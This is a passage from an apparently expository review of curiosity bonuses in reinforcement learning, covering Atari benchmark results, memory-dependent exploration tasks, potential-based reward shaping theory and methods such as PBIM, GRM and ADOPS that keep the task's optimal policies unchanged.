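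The explanation is plausible, though the researchers did not test it by changing a game's design. In Pong, the curious agent made its rallies longer while its score levelled off, because it was maximising bounces instead of points. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually became so long that the game emulator malfunctioned. Curious agents scored poorly in other games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, and sometimes did worse than a random agent.

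The large-scale study also includes small tests of the more common setup, in which the bonus is added to a task reward. In a nine-room maze with a single reward at the goal, an agent without a bonus never found the goal. Agents with a bonus typically learned to reach it every time, as long as the maze contained no source of endless randomness.

Results on five sparse-reward Atari games were less clear. After 100 million frames, the bonus raised the average score in Montezuma's Revenge from 1,783 to 2,505 and lowered it in Private Eye from 5,020 to 3,037. In Venture the average rose from 0 to 416, but the reported spread implies that only one of the three runs scored. Burda and colleagues found no large difference overall, though they had not tuned the weight of the bonus.

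### The same learner with and without a bonus

To measure what a bonus contributes, researchers need to keep the rest of the agent the same. Ali Taïga and colleagues did this in 2019 with Rainbow, which combines several improvements to the Deep Q-Network (DQN), an earlier Atari agent. They trained every version for 200 million frames and averaged the results over five random seeds. The game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, so a memorised sequence of moves would not work.

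The benchmark compared pseudo-counts, ICM and RND with a much simpler method called ε-greedy exploration. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action it currently rates highest, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random. Here, ε fell from 1 to 0.01 over the first million frames. The benchmark also included Noisy Networks, which adds random noise to the learner's weights and uses no bonus.

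Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, extended the benchmark to 60 games and two versions of the pseudo-count bonus. They found:

- **Montezuma's Revenge:** RND and both pseudo-count bonuses averaged close to 5,000 points, far above ε-greedy. ICM did not beat it by a large margin. The newer RND bonus did no better than the older pseudo-counts.
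- **Six other hard exploration games:** The bonuses were about level with ε-greedy, except in Gravitar, where ε-greedy did significantly better.
- **Easy exploration games:** The original pseudo-count bonus lowered scores in Asterix, Beam Rider and Space Invaders but raised them in Seaquest. RND and ICM matched ε-greedy without beating it.
- **All 60 games:** Bonuses improved a few games and harmed others by a roughly equal amount. Only Noisy Networks gave a consistent improvement, although it did poorly in Montezuma's Revenge.

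The researchers had tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, which might have made the agents explore too much in other games, so they tuned RND and a pseudo-count bonus again on five easier games. The pseudo-count agent's advantage in Seaquest grew from 120% to 140%, but neither bonus did better on easy games outside the tuning set. Training for 1 billion frames did not help the bonuses on the hard games either.

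These results partly reflect how the games came to be labeled "hard exploration". Researchers classified them as hard because DQN with ε-greedy exploration did badly on them, but a stronger learner with the same simple exploration does much better. Whether a bonus seems necessary can also depend on the learner. In Venture, PPO scored 0 without a bonus and 1,859 with RND, but bonuses made no visible difference when the learner was Rainbow. This may be because Rainbow makes better use of the few rewards it finds by chance. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that progress on such games may come from better credit assignment, or working out which earlier actions led to a reward.

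A better learner can also make an old bonus look more effective. The original pseudo-count agent scored about 3,700 in Montezuma's Revenge after 100 million frames, while Rainbow with the same kind of bonus reached about 5,000 after 200 million. Researchers who introduced a new bonus along with Rainbow and the longer training might have credited the bonus with the extra points.

The benchmark used only RND's bonus formula, so it measures the effect of adding a bonus to a standard learner. A system built around the bonus might do better. The evidence that bonuses help is strong for Montezuma's Revenge, where they produced large gains with both PPO and Rainbow. In most of the other games, much of the performance came from the learner.

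### Never Give Up and Agent57

A bonus that helps in one game and hurts in another would be more useful if the agent could adjust the bonus's weight for each game. The Never Give Up agent partly addressed this by training a family of policies, from almost purely task-driven to highly exploratory, each with a different bonus weight, but it collected the same amount of experience with each policy whether or not that policy was helping.

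This lowered scores in some games. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reports that Never Give Up played Surround about as badly as a random policy, while R2D2, the learner it was based on, achieved the optimal score.

Agent57 keeps the family of 32 policies and adds a controller that chooses one at the start of each episode. The controller treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem and favours the policies that have recently earned the highest game scores. It ignores the curiosity bonus, so it favours an exploratory policy only if that policy scores well in the game. Exploratory policies are likely to be most useful early in training, and the controller can later switch to policies that concentrate on points.

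Agent57 also uses separate networks to estimate the task return and the bonus return. Never Give Up used a single network to estimate their sum, and learning could become unstable when the two rewards differed greatly in size or frequency.

Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. R2D2 had beaten it on 52 games, and MuZero, which plans with a learned model, on 51. Badia and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark may underestimate what people can do, but earlier agents had often failed completely on the remaining games.

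Better exploration accounted for only part of the improvement. In Skiing, the agent receives its reward at the end of the run, including a five-second penalty for each gate it missed, so it has to connect a low score with a mistake made much earlier. Never Give Up did not reach the human benchmark in Skiing or Solaris despite its bonus. For such games, Badia and colleagues let the controller choose how much weight to give distant rewards and doubled the length of the network's training sequences. The longer sequences alone improved R2D2's results in Solaris.

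Agent57 also needed an enormous amount of play. The score tables in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) include results after 90 billion frames, equivalent to almost 48 years at 60 frames per second. They also show how much of its performance came late in training, and how quickly a later agent called MEME learned:

| Game | Agent57, 1 billion frames | Agent57, 90 billion frames | MEME, 200 million frames |
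|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 3,094 | 252,890 | 41,049 |
| Asterix | 2,778 | 763,477 | 861,781 |
| Beam Rider | 2,057 | 283,845 | 68,535 |

Asterix and Beam Rider require little exploration, so Agent57's slow start there cannot be due mainly to rewards that were hard to find.

### Hard exploration since Agent57

Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš (2023), in *Self-supervised network distillation*, argue that RND detects only large changes on the screen and that its bonus fades as the predictor learns. They also train RND's target network, so that it gives similar screens more distinct features and the predictor's task stays difficult for longer. They report completing the first level of Montezuma's Revenge and believe that no agent with intrinsic motivation had done so before. However, one of the 2018 RND runs had already visited all 24 rooms and passed the level once, with a best score of 17,500.

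Other approaches have scored much higher in the game. Ecoffet and colleagues reported 400,000 points in 2019, according to Taïga and colleagues. Badia and colleagues place that work among methods that avoid part of the exploration problem by using handcrafted features, knowledge of the game or special pre-training.

Agents with bonuses have met the human benchmark on the hard Atari games since 2020. The remaining issues are the resources that training requires and which tasks benefit from a bonus. Recent studies use smaller experiments to address the second.

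In *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration*, Yamani, Williams and MacDonald (2026) trained agents using only camera images on five simulated control tasks, such as catching a ball in a cup. Their bonus combined the error in reconstructing an image with the error in predicting what would follow. They trained each agent for 1 million steps with five random seeds and tested several ways of choosing past experiences for further training.

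The bonus improved nearly all the methods, and some improved even in a walking task with frequent rewards. But in a running task, rewarding prediction errors lowered performance, and the best agent had no bonus. Yamani and colleagues present learning curves instead of a table of final scores, and some of their comparison methods fell short of previously published results. This makes their experiments better evidence that a bonus can help than of how much it helps.

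### What the agent can remember

Finding something new is useful only if the agent can learn from it. In 2026, Malegaonkar and colleagues tested this by using two episodic bonuses, E3B and NovelD, on agents with five kinds of neural memory and on a control agent with none, with ten random seeds for every combination.

Their hardest task, MysteryPath, is a grid with an invisible path to a goal. An agent that steps off the path returns to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode. The agent therefore has to discover the path by making mistakes and remember what it finds. In the basic version it receives a reward only for reaching the goal. The researchers also tried three other reward schemes:

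- **Progress reward:** The agent earns an additional 0.1 for each step of progress along the path.
- **Distractor reward:** The agent earns small rewards about as often, but only for returning to squares it already knows.
- **Penalty:** The agent loses 1/128 for each step off the path.

The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached the goal, first without a bonus and then with E3B:

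| Memory | Goal reward only | Progress reward | Distractor reward | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 → 0 | 5 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| GRU | 14 → 18 | 31 → 18 | 3 → 18 | 0 → 17 |
| LSTM | 14 → 17 | 26 → 18 | 6 → 18 | 0 → 17 |
| Mamba-2 | 20 → 34 | 44 → 31 | 2 → 34 | 0 → 31 |
| RetNet | 16 → 56 | 75 → 61 | 7 → 55 | 0 → 55 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17 → 63 | 67 → 65 | 2 → 62 | 0 → 58 |

All five memory designs did badly with only the goal reward. Adding the E3B bonus helped RetNet and GatedDeltaNet far more than the two older designs, GRU and LSTM, and it reduced the success rate of the agent with no memory to almost zero. Even the best combination failed in more than a third of episodes after 20 million training steps, so a small grid can still be difficult when it requires both exploration and memory.

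In a second task, which required less memory, the agent had to find an object near the start and later use it to choose between two branches of a corridor. GRU, LSTM and RetNet did no better than chance without a bonus, but E3B raised their success rates from about 50% to between 91% and 98%. Once the bonus had encouraged them to look for the object, they only had to remember which of two possibilities they had seen. In a third task, the agent saw ten symbols on a fixed schedule and had to repeat them in reverse order. It could not influence what it saw, and neither bonus had a substantial effect.

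The progress and distractor rewards show that a bonus can still help when rewards are frequent. Rewarding progress taught the agent about the path directly, and adding E3B then lowered the success of four of the five memory designs. NovelD interfered less and raised GatedDeltaNet's success from 67% to 82%. The distractor reward taught the agent nothing useful about the path, and adding E3B restored success to about the level it had reached with only the goal reward. A designer deciding whether to add a bonus should therefore consider what the existing reward teaches, as well as how often the agent receives it.

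The penalty had an even larger effect than the distractor. It left the best possible policy unchanged, because an agent that knows the path never incurs it. Without a bonus, though, every agent learned to stay on squares it knew were safe until time ran out. E3B's bonus added 2.6 times as much reward per step as the penalty removed, while NovelD's added only 0.3 times as much, and both raised GatedDeltaNet's success to nearly 60%. The bonus therefore did not have to exceed the penalty to get the agent exploring again. The same kind of penalty caused no such collapse in the corridor task, where the agent could not avoid it by staying put.

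## When does an added reward change which behaviour is best?

An added reward can make the wrong behaviour optimal if the agent earns more of it by neglecting the task than by doing it. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the standard example, a bicycle-riding agent that was at first rewarded for riding towards the goal but not penalised for riding away. The agent circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning the reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and losing nothing on the way back.

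Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) recount a similar failure in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*. A soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

In a small example, square A is three steps from a goal, B is two steps away and C is one. From C, the agent can either step onto the goal, which ends the episode, or take a one-way passage back to A. The designer adds a reward of 1 for every step that brings the agent closer to the goal. A lap from A through B and C back to A then earns 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, and the agent can repeat it forever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, endless laps from A are worth about 67. Going straight to the goal also earns the added rewards along the way, but it is better than looping only if the goal itself is worth more than about 65.

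One fix is to reward each place only once. The street-navigation agent in *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) earned part of the goal reward when it was within 200 metres of its destination, but only once per place and only while it was getting closer. The designers wanted to stop it from collecting these early rewards around the goal instead of going to it. They acknowledge that a longer route could still earn slightly more than a shorter one.

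### Potential-based shaping

The approach reward fails because the agent gains by advancing and loses nothing by retreating. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out what the charge for retreating should be. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential at each step:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

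They proved that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever scores the designer chooses. In the three-square example, suitable potentials are 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. At γ = 1, a lap now earns nothing:

| Step | Plain approach reward | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| B to C | 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| C to A | 0 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Whole lap | 2 | 0 |

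The proof consists of adding up the shaping rewards along a path. Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The shaping rewards contribute

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

to the return. The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, because after T steps everything has cancelled except the two ends:

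γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first of these terms shrinks to zero as T grows. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on the agent's starting state. Suppose two policies have expected returns of 0.82 and 0.61 from a starting state with potential 0.3. With shaping, their returns become 0.52 and 0.31, so the first policy is still better by 0.21. Klassen (2016) points out in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the shift is the same for every policy, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

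With γ below 1, the shaping rewards around a loop don't always cancel out. At γ = 0.9, the steps from A to B, B to C and C to A earn 0.9, 0.8 and −2. A lap starting at B has a discounted total of about −0.27, and endless laps add up to −1, which is −Φ(B). Every other endless path from B has the same total. Bahrpeyma therefore prefers to say only that no policy can raise its return by looping.

### What "necessary" means in the theorem

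Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, only potential-based rewards are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, apart from harmless adjustments such as multiplying the whole reward by a positive number. Any other added reward changes which policy is best in at least one task, though it may not do so in the task at hand.

For example, suppose the agent in the key-and-door grid receives an extra 0.001 at every step until it opens the door. This bonus is not potential-based, because nothing later cancels it out. At γ = 0.99, waiting forever is worth 0.1 and opening the door is worth 1, so the agent should still open it. If opening the door were worth only 0.05, the bonus would make waiting forever optimal.

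*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022) extended the theorem by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve a particular task's optimal policies. Forbes and colleagues proved in 2025 that every non-trivial environment has some harmless added rewards that are not differences of potentials. A designer who does not use the potential-based form therefore loses a guarantee that holds in every task, and has to check the effect in the task at hand.

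### What shaping does to the learner

Shaping that leaves the optimal policies unchanged can only help by letting the agent find them faster. Ng and colleagues suggested using the best achievable return from each state as that state's potential. The best achievable return in the shaped task is then zero everywhere, so the agent can judge an action by its expected immediate shaped reward. A designer who already knew these potentials would have little need for learning, but an estimate of them can help.

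In one experiment, the agent crossed a grid from one corner to the other, losing 1 point per step. Each move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. The potential of a square was an estimate of its value, calculated as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, so a square 8 steps away had a potential of −10. In another grid, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential also depended on how many it had collected. Shaping helped the agent learn this task faster.

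Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gave a more exact account of the effect for Q-learning. In this method, the agent keeps a table of Q-values, its estimates of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step it corrects the relevant entry:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here α is the learning rate and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Wiewiora compared two learners with identical experience. One receives shaping rewards and starts with, for example, a table of zeros. The other receives no shaping rewards and starts with Φ(s) in every entry for state s.

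Suppose γ = 0.9, α = 0.5, Φ(s) = 1 and Φ(s′) = 2, and the task reward is 0. The first learner receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, so its entry rises from 0 to 0.4. The second learner starts with estimates of 1 for s and 2 for s′. Its prediction error is also 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, so its entry rises from 1 to 1.4. The entries still differ by Φ(s), and Wiewiora proved by induction that they always will. Because this difference is the same for every action in a state, both learners rank the actions identically. They also behave identically if they use ε-greedy exploration or any other rule that depends only on differences between Q-values.

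Potential-based shaping thus gives this kind of learner initial guesses, which experience can correct, but bad guesses can slow learning. Wiewiora notes that if the starting values are too low, the agent may need exponential time to find a goal, whereas with optimistic starting values in a deterministic environment, the search takes polynomial time. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives the example of a goal behind a wall, where a potential based on straight-line distance may lead the agent to the wall. The optimal policy is unchanged, but the agent may take longer to find it.

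Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that the equivalence holds for every learner. When a neural network replaces the table, correcting the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others, so the proof no longer applies.

### Potentials that change over time

The original theorem assumes fixed potentials, but a designer may want to revise them as the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this is safe if each step uses the potential in force when the agent leaves a state and the one in force when it arrives at the next:

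F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

The sum still telescopes because the next step subtracts the same number that was added on arrival at a state. Forbes and colleagues note that Wiewiora's equivalence does not extend to these changing potentials.

When the agent leaves a state, the program must subtract the same potential it added when the agent arrived. If it adds 2 on arrival, then revises the potential to 3 and subtracts 3 on departure, the difference of 1 never cancels. Bahrpeyma warns of a similar error in agents that store old experience and learn from it again later. If the program updates the potential for only one end of a stored step, the proof no longer applies to that experience. Updating both ends with the same current potential function restores the ordinary potential-based form for as long as that function stays in use.

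### The end of an episode

The telescoping sum leaves the term γᵀΦ(s_T), which disappears if the episode never ends. If the episode ends after N steps, the term is γᴺΦ(s_N), and the agent's actions can influence the final state s_N.

Suppose an agent starts one step from two exits, in a state with potential 0, and γ = 1. The first exit has a task reward of 1 and a potential of 0, and the second has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 2. With shaping, the agent earns 1 in total by taking the first exit and 2 by taking the second, so the second becomes the best choice. In 2017, Grzes solved this by treating the potential as zero at the last step of every episode, however the episode ends. The shaping reward for the second exit is then zero, and the first exit is best again.

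This correction has a side effect when potentials are negative. If a pit lies next to a square with a potential of −5, falling in ends the episode and earns a shaping reward of 0 − (−5) = 5. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* points out that an agent can therefore get an extra reward for ending in a dangerous state. The theorem still holds at γ = 1, because every way of ending the episode gives the same total shaping reward from a given start. But an agent that has fallen into the pit and never reached the goal has not yet observed that reaching the goal gives the same total.

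### Why ordinary curiosity bonuses are not covered

Ordinary curiosity bonuses can change the optimal policy because, unlike potential-based rewards, they do not cancel over a sequence of steps. They also depend on the agent's history and change during training, whereas the 1999 theorem covers fixed rewards for single steps, but neither of these differences is enough by itself to alter the optimal policy. Devlin and Kudenko's potentials also change, and Forbes and colleagues extended the theorem in 2024 to potentials that may depend on everything that has happened in training, provided they meet a condition on how the terms left after cancellation depend on the agent's actions.

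In the three-square loop, a count bonus of 1/√N earns the agent 3 on the first lap, about 2.1 on the second and about 1.7 on the third. The bonus shrinks but is never negative, so the total keeps growing with each lap. With potential-based shaping at γ = 1, the total returns to zero after every lap.

NovelD, which rewards stepping from a familiar observation to a less familiar one, comes closer to the potential-based form because it subtracts one novelty score from another. However, it replaces negative differences with zero, so like the bicycle reward, it does not penalize steps in the opposite direction. It rewards only the first visit to an observation in each episode, which prevents the agent from circling endlessly to collect the bonus but does not make the rewards cancel.

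A designer could include the visit counts in the state, so that the bonus depends on a single step of a larger problem. The bonus would still not cancel out, and Bahrpeyma warns that a guarantee about the larger problem would not carry over to the original task. Researchers have devised ways to convert bonuses into forms that don't change which behaviour is best, but an ordinary bonus added to the task reward can change it.

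### When a lasting bonus outweighs the goal

Without the theorem, the answer depends on the size of the bonus and how long it lasts. Suppose the agent can earn a weighted bonus of 0.1 per step for as long as it stays in one place. At γ = 0.99, staying for ever is worth

0.1 + 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.99² × 0.1 + … = 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10

Now suppose the agent could instead reach a goal on its next step, which would end the episode. If the goal is worth less than 10, the optimal policy is never to reach it. In general, a lasting bonus b outweighs an adjacent goal worth G when

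b > (1 − γ)G

The same condition determines whether the agent should wait for just one step. Waiting gains b but reduces the discounted value of the goal reward by (1 − γ)G, because that reward comes a step later. With a constant bonus, the agent should therefore either go to the goal at once or never go.

The potential-based theorem leads to the same figure of 10. A potential of −10 in every state would give the agent a reward of 0.1 per step, since 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1. With the potential set to zero at the end, the last step would earn an extra 10, which exactly offsets the bonus the agent gives up by finishing. An ordinary bonus has no such final reward, so the agent loses 10 by finishing.

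For the door in the grid, which is worth 1, a lasting bonus of just over 0.01 per step is enough to keep the agent from opening it. The threshold is lower when the door is farther away. If the agent could not open the door until the 21st step and earned no bonus on the way, the door would be worth only 0.82 at the start, and a bonus of about 0.008 per step would be enough.

The discount factor matters just as much. A bonus of 0.1 per step is worth 1 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.999. A time limit reduces these values. Over 100 steps at γ = 0.99, the bonus is worth about 6.3 instead of 10. The calculation assumes that the agent must choose between the goal and the bonus. If it can reach the goal and then return to collecting the bonus, the goal and the bonus need not conflict.

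A bonus meant to measure novelty should eventually run out in any one place, but it can last for ever if the agent finds a source of noise that its model never learns to predict.

### What a fading bonus guarantees

Now suppose the bonus for staying in the same place shrinks as 0.1/√N, where N is the number of visits. At γ = 0.99, staying forever is worth about 1.6 instead of 10. If the adjacent goal is worth 1, waiting another step is worthwhile only while the bonus exceeds 0.01, so the optimal policy is to stay for about 100 steps and then go to the goal. If the goal is worth 5, waiting stops being worthwhile at the fourth visit.

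If the count carries over to the next episode, the agent has no reason to wait there again. If the count resets, as it does in an episodic bonus, waiting is optimal in every episode, however long training lasts. So fading removes the distortion only if the bonus fades over the agent's lifetime.

Even then, the bonus must become small everywhere the agent could go. If no future bonus exceeds b, the total future bonus is at most b/(1 − γ), so the policy that is best for the combined reward falls short of the best task return by at most that amount. At γ = 0.99, limiting the bonus to 0.001 keeps the loss to at most 0.1. But a bonus of 0.1/√N falls to 0.001 only at the 10,000th visit, and every reachable state would need that many visits. In a game where most screens are new, visit counts never get that high. A density model or a prediction network can make the bonus fade sooner, but then the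 limit depends on how the model treats unfamiliar screens.

The argument also depends on discounting. Without it, the bonuses from 10,000 visits to one state add up to about 20, and the total keeps growing roughly with the square root of the number of visits. Even though the bonus per visit approaches zero, the agent could eventually earn more by staying in that state than any finite goal is worth.

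Even when the bonus has become small, the agent's value estimates may still reflect the larger bonuses from earlier in training, and it needs further experience to correct them. Strehl and Littman's guarantee for MBIE-EB accounts for this learning, but it doesn't hold at the bonus weights researchers use in practice.

The bonus can also fade too soon. If it has nearly vanished before the agent first opens the door, opening the door is again the optimal policy, but the agent has never received the reward and has little bonus left to guide it there.

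## Can a curiosity bonus be corrected so that the task still decides the final behaviour?

In theory, designers can correct a curiosity bonus so that the task still decides the final behaviour. They can fade the bonus out, subtract it later, limit it where it would reverse the task's ranking of actions, or reward the agent only for lasting gains in what it has learned. Each method has a proof that depends on assumptions. However, a bonus that leaves the optimal policies unchanged can still guide learning poorly, and in Montezuma's Revenge several corrected bonuses did worse than an ordinary one.

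As Bahrpeyma notes, there is much less theory on whether a modified reward makes a task easier to learn than on whether it preserves the optimal policies. The evidence on ease of learning comes mostly from experiments.

### Changing the bonus's weight during training

Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES), which Behboudian and colleagues published in 2022, fades the added reward to zero before training ends. The agent trains on

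task reward + ζ × bonus

where ζ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after every episode. With C = 1,000, the bonus is at half strength after 500 episodes and gone after 1,000. From then on, the agent trains on the task reward alone, so the optimal policies are those of the original task.

The proof requires no assumptions about the bonus, but the agent needs enough training time after the fade to unlearn any bad behaviour. If the fade is too short, the bonus may disappear before the agent has found the task reward. Behboudian and colleagues developed the method for conventional shaping rewards and tested it in fairly simple environments.

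EIPO (Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization), a method by Chen and colleagues also from 2022, adjusts the weight of the bonus automatically. It maximizes the combined return from the task and the bonus, subject to the constraint that the task return matches that of a policy trained for the task alone. The weight rises when the agent needs to explore and falls when it doesn't. Chen and colleagues reported consistent gains across 61 Atari games.

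If the constraint held exactly, the bonus could only affect the choice between policies that were equally good at the task. In practice, the agent has to estimate the best achievable task return while it is still learning. Forbes and colleagues object that EIPO does not guarantee that the optimal policies stay the same, and that it needs extra networks and computation.

### Taking the bonus back

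In 2024, Forbes and colleagues proposed Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), which pays the bonus as usual during an episode and subtracts all of it at the last step. If F₀, F₁ and so on are the original bonuses in an episode of N steps, the final reward is

−(F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᴺ⁻²F_{N−2}) / γᴺ⁻¹

The division is necessary because the agent discounts the final step by γᴺ⁻¹. Suppose an episode has three steps, γ is 0.9, and the first two bonuses are 1 and 0.5. Their discounted total is 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45. The discount at the third step is 0.81, so the agent loses 1.45/0.81, or about 1.79, from its reward at that step. Discounted to the start of the episode, the loss is exactly 1.45, so it cancels the bonuses' contribution to the return.

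The cancellation also works from the middle of an episode. A later deduction will cancel any bonus the agent has yet to earn, and the agent cannot avoid the deductions for bonuses it has already earned. Its next action therefore cannot change the total effect of the bonus.

This argument holds only if episodes end and the bonus doesn't depend on the agent's later actions. Count bonuses, ICM and RND meet the second condition. Empowerment, which rewards an agent for how much its actions influence its future states, generally does not.

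The deduction is deliberately delayed so that the agent can follow the bonus for a while before it learns that the bonus adds no net reward in the long run. But large deductions at the end can teach the agent that the last part of an episode is bad, even though the goal may be there. Forbes and colleagues therefore tested a normalised version, which first subtracts the average bonus so that rewards are close to zero on average throughout the episode.

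Their more general method, Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), allows earlier deductions. In the version they tested, the program subtracts each bonus after D steps, with the appropriate discounting:

F′ₜ = Fₜ − Fₜ₋D / γᴰ

At the last step, GRM subtracts any bonuses it has not yet subtracted. A delay of zero cancels each bonus immediately, while a delay longer than the episode leaves all the subtraction to the last step, as in PBIM. Forbes and colleagues proved that GRM preserves the optimal policies as long as it subtracts every bonus exactly once and never before the agent receives it. They also proved that every potential-based reward that preserves the optimal policies can be written as a form of GRM.

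They tested the methods in DoorKey, where the agent must unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus was α/n, where n is the number of visits during the episode to a combination of square and key possession. In the hardest setting, α was 0.025 and γ was 0.995. By the threshold for a lasting bonus, delaying an adjacent goal for one step is worthwhile while the next bonus exceeds 1 − γ, or 0.005. That holds for the first four visits to a square, so the plain bonus gave the agent a reason to dawdle. The table shows what happened over 10 million training steps:

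| Bonus | Training steps to converge | Average episode length at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | Did not converge | 634.8 |
| Plain count bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM | Did not converge | 634.7 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| GRM, delay of 10 | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| GRM, delay of 10, normalised | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| GRM, delay of 1 | 5.86 million | 35.7 |
| GRM, delay of 1, normalised | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

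The agent with the plain bonus reached the goal but took about 25 more steps than the GRM agents. A delay of 10 gave both fast learning and short routes. Normalised PBIM learned quickly, but its routes were far from the shortest. It provably keeps the task's optimal policies, but an agent may not have found one of them when training stops.

With a smaller bonus and γ = 0.99, the plain bonus did little harm. The agent trained with it finished in 37.3 steps on average, compared with 35.9 for the agent without a bonus, and converged sooner than either version of PBIM. The reported spreads come from 16 copies of the environment running in parallel, so they don't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

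Forbes and colleagues also trained agents with RND in a small grid where the shortest route ran along the edge of a cliff. They repeated the training ten times. The agent didn't need a bonus here, since it found the best route in about 500 episodes without one. With plain RND, it needed about 4,000 episodes to get similar rewards and still settled on a worse route. Both versions of GRM with a delay of 1 consistently reached the best route. In a longer grid, where the researchers expected a bonus to help more, the agent without one was still among the best. These tests are better evidence that the correction can limit a bonus's harm than that it speeds up learning.

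### Why PBIM breaks in long episodes

The deduction grows exponentially with the length of the episode. For an episode of 2,000 steps with γ = 0.99, the final reward is the discounted bonus total divided by

0.99¹⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0000000019

which is the same as multiplying it by about half a billion. If the bonuses were worth only 1 at the start of the episode, the agent would lose about 500 million points at the end.

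Discounting reduces this loss to 1 when it is valued from the first step. Near the end of the episode, however, it is barely discounted, so the learner has to process a very large negative number. In DoorKey, the longest possible episode of 640 steps gives a factor of about 600 at γ = 0.99 and about 25 at γ = 0.995. Episodes in Montezuma's Revenge can last 4,500 steps, which gives a factor of more than 10¹⁹ at γ = 0.99.

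Forbes and colleagues observed rewards of this size when they tried PBIM in that game in 2025. Almost immediately, the agent began choosing to stand still with near certainty, and it never explored or scored.

GRM avoids the largest factors if the delay is short. At γ = 0.99, a bonus deducted one step later grows by only 1%, while one deducted 10 steps later grows by about 11%. But with a short delay, the agent gets little benefit from each bonus before losing it. If the delay is one step and two successive bonuses are 0.50 and 0.52, the agent receives about 0.015 at the second step. A run of equal bonuses gives a small penalty at every step after the first, because the program deducts slightly more than it adds.

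### Changing the bonus only where it would reverse a choice

PBIM and GRM make the total effect of the bonus the same for every action, which is more than is needed to keep the same action best. If one action has a task return of 1 and another has 0.5, a bonus of 0.2 for the second doesn't change which is better, so there is no need to cancel it.

Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), which Forbes and colleagues introduced in 2025, allows such differences. The agent keeps separate estimates of the task return and the bonus return, as RND agents already do. Write V_task and V_bonus for the returns expected under the current policy from the present state. For a particular action, Q_task is the expected task return, F is the immediate bonus, and γV_bonus(s′) is the discounted bonus return from the next state. The program first computes how far the action's combined return falls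 below the current policy's:

gap = (V_task + V_bonus) − (Q_task + F + γV_bonus(s′))

It then adds a correction to the bonus:

- If the action is worse than the current policy for the task, the correction is min(0, gap − ε), where ε is a tiny positive number.
- Otherwise, the correction is max(0, gap).

Suppose the current policy has an expected task return of 1.0 and an expected bonus return of 0.1, for a combined return of 1.1. Going right has a task return of 0.9 but a bonus return of 0.5, so it would look better, with a combined return of 1.4. The program lowers the bonus by slightly more than 0.3, which puts the combined return for going right just below 1.1. If going right had a bonus return of 0.1, its combined return would already be below 1.1, and the program would leave the bonus unchanged.

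Now suppose going left has a task return of 1.05 and no bonus. It is better for the task, but its combined return is below the current policy's 1.1. The program adds 0.05 to make the two equal.

A tie between two actions might not be enough to make the agent switch. The proof therefore assumes that training ends only in what Forbes and colleagues call a stable policy. A policy is unstable if changing one action in one state would be no worse under the current policy, and changing it back would be strictly worse under the new one. In the example, trying left is no worse for the agent than going right, and once it goes left regularly, the correction makes going right worse. Forbes and colleagues argue that any competent learner would discover such a small improvement. This is reasonable if the agent is still trying alternatives, but less certain if it has almost stopped exploring.

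The method doesn't need episodes to end, and it allows the bonus to depend on future actions. But it relies on estimates of the task and bonus returns, and these estimates are poor early in training. A variant called ADOPES (Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Explicit Shaping) therefore multiplies the correction by a weight that rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the agent starts with the ordinary bonus and the correction gradually takes full effect.

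### The test in Montezuma's Revenge

Forbes and colleagues added each correction to the same combination of PPO and RND. They adapted PIES by applying its fading weight to the curiosity bonus and reducing that weight after each training update instead of each episode. The bonus reached zero halfway through training. For GRM, they tried a wide range of delays with one run each and chose a delay of 1 because shorter delays worked best.

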